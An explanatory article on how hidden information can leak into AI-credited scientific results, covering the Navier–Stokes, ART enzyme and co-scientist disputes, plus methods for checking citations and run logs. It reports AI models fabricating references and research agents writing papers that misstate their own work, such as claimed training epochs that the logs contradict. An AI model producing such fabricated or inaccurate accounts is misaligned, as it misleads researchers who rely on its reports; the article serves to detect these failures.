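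### During the task

**Memory between sessions.** Some assistants save notes on earlier conversations and add them to the input of later ones. Suppose the biochemist mentions in March that a colleague has a preliminary value of about 40 nanomolar. In June she opens what looks like a new conversation, asks about X and Y, and gets 40. She may take this as independent support for her colleague's number when it is actually the same number. A model can repeat a single fact far more reliably from a saved note than from training, because the note is in the input word for word. A complete record of the input would contain the note, but a chat window may show only what she typed. In a shared workspace, the note could come from someone else's session.

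**Live search.** A model with a search tool can find information published after its training cut-off date. A test of whether it could have predicted a 2026 result from the literature of 2025 must therefore restrict its searches as well as its training data. Filtering by date helps only partly, because a page first published in 2024 may contain a later update or a link to a newer story whose headline gives the answer away. A search engine's preview can also reveal the answer, even if the model never opens the page. A log preserves this evidence if it stores the text of each search result. Web addresses alone may not be enough, because pages change. Some operators let their models read only a cached copy of the web, which investigators can search later if the operator keeps it and discloses its date.

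An AI agent that can read a folder may learn undisclosed information from file names, column headings, code comments and old versions of documents. Folders prepared for a test are especially risky, because whoever built the test needed the answers for grading and may have left them there. Agents working in parallel can also pass hints to each other through shared notes. Logs should record every command the agents run and its output, including lists of files.

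### Through the people involved

Choosing a problem for an AI system reveals that someone thinks the problem is worth solving. Asking for a counterexample rather than a proof also reveals which answer the person expects. Examples in a prompt can reveal the expected answer by accident. If a biochemist shows the system how to format its answers using three molecules that bind between 30 and 60 nanomolar, the next value it gives will probably fall in that range.

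Undisclosed information can also influence which output people report. Suppose an assistant makes twenty independent guesses at the affinity of Y, each with the 15% chance of success from the earlier calculation. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. Someone who has heard the true value can pick the right guess and present it as the system's discovery. This can happen without dishonesty, because a half-remembered talk may be enough to make one guess look more promising than the rest.

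The final prompt and the published answer reveal little about such choices. An investigator would also need the earlier prompts, the discarded outputs and an account of what the people involved knew at the time. Run logs do not record what those people learned in conversation.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by these equations must stay smooth. The official formulation has four versions. A proof of version A or B would show that the flow stays smooth. Versions C and D allow a smooth external force to act on the fluid, and a proof of either would show that the flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its agents had proved C and D by constructing a blow-up,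 a flow whose speed grows without limit in a finite time.

A day earlier, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had announced a blow-up for the forced Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). The two collaborated privately rather than for their employers, and they used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project.

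| Date in 2026 | Event | According to |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their blow-up for forced Euler | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium problems and launches its effort | OpenAI |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach their Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | The two sides talk | Both |
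| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish | Both |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes | Both |

Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his Codex sessions or given the model access to them. Willison quotes him as saying that he was told the model did not look up user data, but that he got no answer about training. Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used his drafts.

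OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and says nobody accessed "specific user data" to solve the problem. It also says that, "while unlikely", it cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The denial covers somebody looking up the drafts, but not the possibility that information from them reached the models through training. "Derived" could refer to the text of a draft or only to a record of which answers a user accepted.

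OpenAI's rules may not have allowed it to train on these sessions. Live Science's *why would you ruin your career* notes that nobody has established whether Buckmaster used Codex under an enterprise agreement, which would govern the use of his data. The dates leave limited time for the sessions to have entered the training data, but do not rule it out. Only 13 days separate the breakthrough from the start of training, but the pair had worked on the problem for most of a year before that. OpenAI also says it kept training the model while the agents were working and switched them to a newer version partway through. Its post gives no date after which user data could no longer have entered. OpenAI also used Codex to combine the most useful ideas from different groups of agents, so the training data of the model behind Codex matters too.

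Live search is easier to assess. The agents could read a cached version of the internet, but the pair's results were not public until two days after the agents finished. The cache could have contained the earlier research that both efforts built on.

By OpenAI's own account, people influenced the search. The rumour prompted the company to try the Millennium problems, and it decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after about 100 agents had resolved an Euler problem in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems and included the Euler solution in their prompt. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. Buckmaster says that OpenAI first told him the model had received only the problem statement, and that he learned of the team's role only later in the conversation.

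The rumour was also partly wrong. OpenAI believed that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, but their result was on forced Euler, which OpenAI learned only after finishing its own proof. Even a mistaken report can therefore lead a company to devote a lot of computing power to a problem. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough for others to find it with AI agents. The rumour explains why OpenAI started when it did, but not how the agents found their construction.

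The method is the strongest argument for some further influence. Buckmaster says that almost nobody else was approaching the prize problem through a smooth force, and that a model given only the problem statement would not find this route in a few days. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says the proofs "differ significantly".

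The similarity is weak evidence of leakage, because both proofs build on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed in published papers over several years. Buckmaster credits them with its basic idea, and OpenAI's paper places its construction in the same line of work. Versions C and D are also in the official problem description, and OpenAI says it gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. A system that had read the published papers could therefore have produced a similar proof without the drafts. An arbitrary choice that appears in both the drafts and OpenAI's proof, but not in the earlier papers, would be better evidence. Buckmaster had not seen OpenAI's proof when he raised his concerns.

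OpenAI's Euler result is some evidence that its agents did not depend on the drafts. The agents found a blow-up with no external force, which is at least as hard as finding one with a force, because the force is allowed to be zero. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters that the method was totally different from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The drafts could still have helped indirectly, because Buckmaster thought the pair's work suggested a path to the unforced case.

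OpenAI offered to show the pair all its prompts. Seeing them would help to establish what its staff told the agents, but not what the model had learned in training. On 19 October, The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reported that mathematicians still could not agree on whether OpenAI had solved the problem or whether the process amounted to plagiarism. By then, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, a team checking the result had also found that the written proof did not match its version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and OpenAI had confirmed this. The mismatch does not show whether the drafts contributed. In November, Im called the suspicion of influence plausible but offered no new evidence for it.

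### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had found an uncharacterised system in the DNA of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a gene for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and an array of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. The array resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what ART does.

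Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to look for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases in a large database, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed repeats in the DNA beside an odd-looking enzyme gene and filed a report for human review. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, states that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by reading the DNA sequence directly.

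Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had worked with Anthropic's models for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, relaying a New York Times report. He told CNN that he had also shared his analyses. Dated drafts and conversations can show that he had the finding first and that Anthropic's servers received it, but not that it reached the model that ran the search.

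Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. As The Insider reports it, this denial is broader than OpenAI's because it addresses training and makes no exception for de-identified data. Anthropic's policy permits training on conversations from some personal accounts, so the strength of the denial depends largely on which models and conversations it covers. An outsider would need access to the training data to confirm it.

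Mestre told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thinks information related to his research may somehow have entered the training data, or Anthropic's scientists may have contributed more prior knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He considers the second explanation more plausible.

Anthropic says its researchers were involved only in the initial instructions and the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. But by asking for reverse transcriptases in those instructions, the researchers narrowed the search from 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins to somewhat more than 200,000 enzymes. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin who was not involved, points out that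 four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. However, undisclosed information isn't needed to explain their interest in reverse transcriptases, since biologists have long used these enzymes as tools.

The people who run a search may also have influenced the model before the search began. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a single team that works on everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments. If that training included exercises on repeated DNA or unusual enzymes, the model would already have learned something about what its trainers find interesting. A transcript that begins with the search would not show this influence.

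The agents also had access to published literature. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described the reverse transcriptase in a giant phage called MarsHill, along with a non-coding region beside it. Anthropic acknowledges that the enzyme was known, but claims to be the first to recognize the repeats and their link to the partner gene, and to propose that the enzyme, repeats and gene form a family of systems. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that the agent searched the literature after it had noticed and measured the repeats. That search could test whether the discovery was new but could not have prompted it.

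Mestre adds that his group had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. The fewer suitable experiments the agents had to choose from, the less surprising this coincidence would be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system. If so, other biologists were close to the same discovery, which makes it more believable that two groups could reach it separately.

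The source of the ART claim is public DNA sequences, in which anyone can count the repeats. The dispute is over what led the agents to look there and to find the pattern interesting. The transcripts support Anthropic's account of what happened during the run, but they cannot rule out a hint absorbed in training. There is no public evidence that Mestre's drafts provided one.

### Google's co-scientist and the phage tails

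An earlier case raised a similar suspicion but had a more ordinary explanation. In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating agents built on Gemini 2.0 that proposes and ranks research hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, was one of its first users. His team studies pieces of DNA called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, which spread between bacteria inside particles that resemble phages. These elements make the particle's head but take its tail from a phage, and the tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter.

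The team had spent about a decade trying to learn how the same elements had ended up in different species of bacteria. It had already found, in experiments it had not yet published, that the heads can leave the cell without tails and then pick up tails from phages that infect other species. The researchers put the question to the co-scientist. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the elements interact with the tails of diverse phages to widen their range of hosts.

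Penadés told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and that the company said it did not. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025), which describes the system, says the system reached the hypothesis independently, before the experimental result was public.

Michael Le Page then pointed out in *New Scientist* that the researchers had given the system their own 2023 paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, whose title contains much of the answer. Penadés agreed that all the pieces had been published, though in different places. The 2023 paper did not contain the whole answer. At the time, the team thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The team later discovered that they could also pick up loose tails outside the cell.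 Le Page suggested that the co-scientist may have succeeded because it missed this apparent restriction, which had held the researchers back.

Under this explanation, the hypothesis is the kind of inference Swanson looked for. It combines two published premises, that the elements take tails from phages and that the same elements occur in several species. The premise about tails was also in the material the team supplied. The result can therefore be explained without a private file. However, Google's denial covers only access to Penadés's computer, so a hint could still have come from another document in Gemini's training data or from an online search.

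The team knew the answer when it chose the question and the background material, and this could also have helped the system. It is less likely that people picked out the right hypothesis afterwards, because the system offered only five and ranked the right one first itself. Still, Google chose which of its early trials to publicise, and one success does not show how often the system would find an unpublished answer.

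## Checking a claim against the published literature

Companies hold most of the records that could reveal leakage, but anyone can search the published literature, so the biochemist can start there. Suppose she asks for a reference, and the assistant names a 2011 paper with authors, a title, a journal and a DOI, the permanent identifier that a publisher gives an article. She can then work through four questions in order:

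1. Does the cited work exist?
2. Does it state that X binds Y at 40 nanomolar?
3. Does its evidence support that statement?
4. If the assistant cites nothing, or the cited work fails one of these tests, does any other work state the claim?

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI-generated health misinformation, points out that a displayed citation often settles only the first of these, and sometimes settles none of them.

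### Does the cited work exist?

Automatic reference checkers look up a reference's identifier, such as a DOI, in a registry and compare the title, first author, year and journal recorded there with those in the reference. If there is no identifier, they search databases for the title and score how closely the best results resemble it. Raising the score required for a match excludes more invented titles that resemble real ones, but also more real references that contain typing errors.

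A working DOI doesn't prove that a reference is real, because the link can lead to an unrelated article. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders and found that 35 of its 176 references were fabricated. GPT-4o gave a DOI for 33 of the 35, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. Fabrication was much rarer for major depression (6% of references) than for binge eating disorder (28%) or body dysmorphic disorder (29%), so checks matter most on less familiar topics.

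The details of a fabricated reference can also be plausible. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) examines one from the same study, which cites an article on single-session therapy in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The article does not exist, but its three listed authors are real and have published together, the volume number fits the year, and the DOI begins like others from that journal.

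Checkers can also flag real references as suspicious. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, took 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI tools for searching academic papers, and ran them through a checker. It marked seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real. Some had no DOI, some had a different title in an earlier version, and one had lost the word "Cite" from "Cite Unseen". Tay explains that search tools like these rarely invent references because they retrieve records first, and ordinary code can then check that every citation in the answer matches a retrieved record.

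A reference that matches nothing may still be a garbled version of a real one. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from Google Scholar that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him, but he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, though the reference listed the journal as *Nature* and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. The dental journal later corrected the reference. If the biochemist cannot find the 2011 paper, she should look for similar titles by the same authors before giving up on it.

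A fabricated reference does not show that the claim is also fabricated. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University's School of Nursing, told CBS News in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that the problem arises when an author states a fact and then asks an AI for a citation. The author may have had good grounds for the fact. Topaz began to investigate after an AI tool put a fake reference into one of his own papers, which an editor caught only after several rounds of review.

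### Two audits of published references

Topaz and colleagues published their study of fabricated references in *The Lancet* in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they examined 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. For each reference, their program looked up the identifier and compared the record with the details in the citing paper. After several filters to remove false alarms, the program searched for the remaining suspicious references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the four contained its title.

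The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that researchers audited 97.1 million references and judged 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, to be fabricated. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, so readers can't expect a warning.

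In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives, using a 10% sample for PubMed Central. An initial title search matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove items that were not academic works and to clean up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched for these in Google Scholar.

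They did not treat whatever remained as fabricated. The unmatched share had been stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they took the earlier level as the ordinary error rate of their method and counted only the rise above it. These are their estimates for August 2025:

| Archive | Main fields | Non-existent share of references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
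| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives would have gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few of these among many real references, so a mostly accurate reference list doesn't guarantee that the source cited for a particular claim exists.

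The larger number of archives explains only part of the gap between 146,932 and 4,046. Both audits cover PubMed Central, where the papers in Zhao's sample have about 51 references each. A rate of 0.27% is therefore about 1,390 non-existent references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 at the end of 2025, about 27 times fewer.

The main reason is probably how they selected references. Practical Neurology notes that their audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so it could enter the audit only if a person or program had attached a wrong one. The audit may therefore have excluded many fabricated references. The researchers also estimated that 91% of flagged references really were fabricated (precision), but they did not estimate what share of all fabricated references their program found (recall). The figure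 of 4,046 is best read as a minimum.

Zhao and colleagues could instead overcount hallucinated references, because their method would include any increase in citations to reports, software or obscure journals that the databases lack. They consider their estimate conservative because they checked only titles and tolerated misspellings. They also found more non-existent references in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports their explanation but does not show that AI caused the whole increase.

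A smaller study suggests that the *Lancet* audit misses many invalid references. *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells a reference checker, analysed more than 4,000 publications from 2025. Naddaf and Quill report that the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found at least one invalid reference in 65 of them, or about 1.6% of the full sample. The *Lancet* audit's rate for the same year was one in 458, or 0.2%. The two samples cover different fields, but the 1.6% is a minimum because the tool marked a few hundred more publications as carrying some risk, and nobody checked those by hand.

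### What a flag is worth

Real references so outnumber fabricated ones that even a very accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms. A checker that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 real references would produce about 9,700 false alarms on 97.1 million references, more than twice the 4,046 that Topaz and colleagues judged fabricated. If their 91% precision holds for all 4,046, about 360 of those are mistakes, so their filters wrongly flagged only about one real reference in 270,000.

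A reference flagged by a checker is much more likely to be fabricated if it came straight from a chatbot than if it appeared in a journal article. The checker in Tay's test flagged 7% of real references. Suppose a checker with this rate also catches 95% of fabricated ones. If a chatbot makes up 20% of its references, a flagged one has about a 77% chance of being fabricated. In PubMed Central papers, where perhaps 0.27% of references are fabricated, the chance is only 3.5%.

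Anyone who wants to accuse a particular author has to check the references by hand, and even then some cases cannot be resolved. Of the 100 publications that *Nature*'s journalists examined, 22 had been flagged for references that turned out to be genuine. Another 13 remained unclear, for example because they cited regional journals in languages other than English. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the ordinary error rate, but as a result they cannot say which references are fake.

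### arXiv's sanctions

False alarms are more serious when a flag can lead to a one-year ban from arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced this penalty for submissions containing "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors had not checked a language model's output. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include hallucinated references and a leftover note telling the authors to fill in the real numbers from their experiments. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them.

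One offence is enough for a ban, but a moderator must first flag it and a section chair must confirm the evidence, according to ETV Bharat (2026). The author can also appeal. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the condition after the ban more mildly, telling CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv would require peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases" and typically lift the restriction after three such papers.

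arXiv's size makes enforcement difficult. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier (Gault, 2026). At about 30 references per paper, the average in Zhao's data, that is 1.2 million references a month. An automatic checker with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag about 120, and one with a rate of 7% about 85,000. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police. In October arXiv also limited each researcher to two submissions a month because its volunteer moderators could not keep up.

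Before these changes, screening missed many non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions passed moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained in the published versions. Grounded AI's chief executive, Joe Shockman, told *Nature* that his company's tool flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch many of them. Both observations could be true if journals reject the worst manuscripts but don't check the references in the ones they accept.

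The ban also covers only errors that are easy to prove. An author who runs a reference checker before submitting can avoid the ban and still cite real papers for claims those papers do not contain.

### Does the work support the claim?

Even if the 2011 paper exists, it may report 40 micromolar rather than 40 nanomolar, which would mean the binding is a thousand times weaker. It may have measured the mouse version of X, or a close relative of Y. Or it may mention 40 nanomolar in its introduction and cite a 1998 paper for the number, in which case the biochemist has to follow the references back until she reaches a measurement.

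*When fluency outpaces provenance* describes SourceCheckup, a 2025 test of whether the sources that language models cited supported the medical statements in their answers. Answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model retrieved documents, partly because long answers contain many statements. If each of ten statements has an independent 95% chance of being supported by its source, the chance that all ten are supported is only about 60%.

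More recent work has extended such tests to research agents. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Onweller and colleagues in which citations led to real sources that did not support the claims. The usual method is to break an answer into claims, take the cited text for each, and have another model judge whether it supports the claim. Tay mentions a tool called SemanticCite, which sorts claims into supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain.

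Such a judge can miss a number that appears only in a figure or supplementary file, or in an article it cannot read in full. It may also accept a sentence about "the binding of Y" that concerns a different protein. Zhao and colleagues believe that unsupported citations are more common than non-existent ones, and that reliable ways of detecting them are still being developed. For a single important number, reading the paper is still the better check.

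A judge of this kind mostly tests whether the source states the claim. The biochemist needs her own expertise to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. She would check how many times the researchers repeated the measurement, whether their method can measure binding this tight, and whether anyone has since corrected or retracted the paper.

Papers with invented data can pass every check except this last one. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* looked for reviews that relied on articles from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. It found 17 that cited such articles three or more times, including one whose references contained 13 retracted paper-mill articles. A US federal rule cited another of the 17 in January 2023, when it added uterine cancer to the health conditions linked to the World Trade Center attacks. The citation shows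 how invented data could reach a regulation through a review, though it does not mean that this rule depended on such data.

### When nothing is cited

If the assistant gives no reference, the biochemist has to search for the claim itself, and "40 nanomolar" is a poor search term. A paper could give the value as 0.04 micromolar, or as a pKd of 7.4, the negative logarithm of the constant in moles per litre. It could use an older name for X or a company's code for Y. The value might also be in a patent, a thesis, a supplementary table or a database of binding measurements.

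Even a careful search can miss the paper, but there is a way to estimate how often. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture, and it works for papers as well. Suppose the biochemist and a librarian search separately for papers on the binding of X. She finds 40, the librarian finds 50, and 25 are on both lists. Her search thus caught 25 of the librarian's 50 papers, or half. If it also caught half of all the relevant papers, there must be about 80. In general,

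N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the two searches found, m is the number they have in common, and N is the estimated total. Together the two searches found 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 different papers, so they missed about 15. With numbers this small the estimate is rough. A standard formula for the sampling error gives a range of about 67 to 92 papers in all, or between 2 and 27 missed.

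The method assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a paper's appearance in one does not change its chance of appearing in the other. Real searches usually aren't, because both tend to find well-known papers in major journals and miss the same obscure ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the total too low. If another 30 papers existed only in theses that neither person's databases cover, the searches would still find 40 and 50 papers, with 25 in common, and the formula would still give 80 when the true number was 110.

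At face value, the two searches found 65 of 80 papers, or 81%. If neither list contains the value for Y, and a paper reporting it would have been as easy to find as the others, the probability of an uncited public source falls from the initial 25% to about 6%. In the earlier example, a single search with a 70% chance of success reduced it to 9%. The real reduction is probably smaller, because a number in a supplementary table is harder to find than a paper about X.

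Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to find published solutions to Erdős problems that a database still listed as open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive mistook failed searches for evidence that no solutions existed and announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems.

The episode also shows that a language model can be useful for a second search, since it can recognise a result that a paper states in unfamiliar terms. The biochemist could repeat her search with an AI tool and open every paper it returns. But if the tool uses the same index as her first search, the two searches are not independent, and a second failure adds less evidence than it seems to.

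### Planted sources

Finding a source counts in a claim's favour, but the source itself may be made up. As a test, researchers invented a disease called bixonimania and put fake papers about it online. Chatbots then told users about the disease as if it were real.

A claim about bixonimania would pass the first two questions, because the papers exist and state it, but fail the third, because no patient ever had the disease. A chatbot that describes the disease may have drawn on the planted papers, or it may have generated an answer from the name in the question. An arbitrary detail that appears in both the answer and the papers would be better evidence that it drew on them, as with the Navier–Stokes drafts.

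Fake sources can also arise by accident. When several papers cite the same invented work, Google Scholar may give that work its own entry. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries had increased steeply since 2024. Their checker accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so an invented reference that enough authors copied would count as real. Tay warns that academic search tools have the same weakness if the indexes they use include fake records. Invented people can spread in this way too. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, describes fake researchers in the academic record with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen.

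The biochemist should count measurements rather than papers, because ten papers can all repeat one planted number. For each paper that gives 40 nanomolar, she can check who did the experiment, whether that person and laboratory exist, and whether the raw data are available. If every paper traces back to the same preprint by an unknown author, she has only one source, and a second laboratory should measure the binding before she relies on the figure.

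## Checking a claim against the records of the run

If the literature search finds nothing, the biochemist can check the run log. If the 40 nanomolar figure entered the model's context during the task, a complete log will contain it somewhere before the reply, and she can see where it came from.

### What a run log has to contain

| Record | What to keep | What its absence can hide |
|---|---|---|
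| Model | Exact version and settings, with any change partway through | Which model produced the number, and so whose training data matter |
| Prompts | Every instruction, including those the operator adds and the user never sees | Hints in hidden instructions or formatting examples |
| Stored memory | The text of each saved note in the input, and the session it came from | A colleague's value from an earlier conversation |
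| Retrieved documents | The text as the model received it, with its address and the time | A page that has changed since |
| Tool calls | Every command and its full output, including lists of files | A revealing file name, or a calculation that never took place |
| Code | The version that ran, with its software libraries | A result that came from a different method |
| Data | Input files and every results file | A number copied from the wrong experiment |
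| Discarded work | Failed runs, rejected answers and who chose between them | A lucky result picked from many |

Each entry also needs a timestamp, because the order of events can rule out a source. If the model first wrote "40 nM" at 14:02 and opened a paper containing that value at 14:10, the paper did not supply the number, although a preview in an earlier search result might have.

With such a log, the biochemist can search for 40 nanomolar in its various forms. A retrieved abstract that gives the value for X and Y would suggest an uncited public source. A passage about the 400-nanomolar relative, followed by a calculation, would suggest inference, and a file called "XY_40nM_final" would suggest leakage. If she finds none of these, the number came from the model itself, and she can't tell from the log whether the model remembered, inferred or guessed it.

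Few users get a log this complete. Ding and colleagues found in a survey that most research agents release no seeds or execution traces. They point out that the earlier "Robot Scientist" machines of the 2000s, which ran experiments in yeast genetics, did log their hypotheses and provenance, in a form that other programs could read.

Commercial services often provide much less information about a run. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied six agents that search the web and write reports, five of them commercial. The commercial agents generally lacked affordable API access and structured logs, so the researchers reconstructed each run from the agent's progress page, which contained only what the company chose to display. Grok's page did not show its planning.

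### Following a number back to its file

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) could look much further into the record because they used a benchmark, Into the Unknown, whose makers released the AI agents' working folders along with the papers the agents wrote. Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. A language model judged the integrity of the 135 submissions and passed only 21. It mostly objected to mismatches between the paper and the work, such as a claim of 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when the logs showed 320.

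One of the papers states that a quantity called half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. The researchers' checker, a program that uses no language model, traced this number in four steps:

1. It took the number and the words around it from the text of the paper.
2. It searched the agent's results files for values that round to 0.8749, and found two. It ignored the paper itself, the code and the agent's prose notes, because a number in a draft doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
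3. It compared the words around the number with the label on each value. The better match was 0.87487, which the output file labels "half_chain_entropy_bits".
4. It repeated the search with ten decoys, which are nearby wrong values from 0.8739 to 0.8759. None of them matched as well, so it certified the claim.

This traces the number to a results file. To establish the rest of its provenance, an auditor would still have to find the command that wrote the file, the version of the code that ran, and the data it used.

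Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for one of its models. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match is a configuration setting that somebody chose before the experiment. The checker did not certify it, and a human annotator also concluded that it came from the wrong source.

### Why a matching number is not a matching source

The biochemist would have the same trouble with 40, because her log might contain a temperature of 40 °C, a volume of 40 microlitres and a reference to page 40 of a PDF. Extra digits help less than one might expect, because agents write so many numbers. Suppose an agent's files contain 20,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A random number in that range with four decimal places then has about an 86% chance of matching at least one of them.

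To measure the problem, Alfaqeeh and colleagues made real claims wrong by adding seven to the last decimal place of their numbers. About 88% of the wrong values still matched something in the agent's files.

Their checker therefore also scores how well the words match:

score = shared words ÷ √(words in either text × words around the claim).

If nine words surround the claim and the label has six words, four of them shared, there are 11 different words in all and the score is 4 ÷ √(11 × 9), or about 0.40. With only one shared word, the score would be 0.09, below the checker's threshold of 0.12. The claim must also score higher than all ten decoys.

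To test the checker, annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the files only as values for something else, and 6 had no source there.

| Rule for accepting a number | Accepted | Traceable | Untraceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 | 50 |
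| The words also match well enough | 103 | 95 | 8 |
| The claim also beats every decoy | 85 | 78 | 7 |

Simple value matching accepted 87% of the untraceable claims in one sample and 95% in the other. The strict checker was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). Both annotators belonged to the research team, but they worked without seeing the checker's verdicts and agreed on nearly all the claims they both labelled.

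The strict checker certifies only about a third of traceable claims, after adjusting for how the researchers chose their sample. Annotators could still trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in the other. An uncertified claim is therefore more likely to be traceable than not, so a lack of certification is not proof of fabrication.

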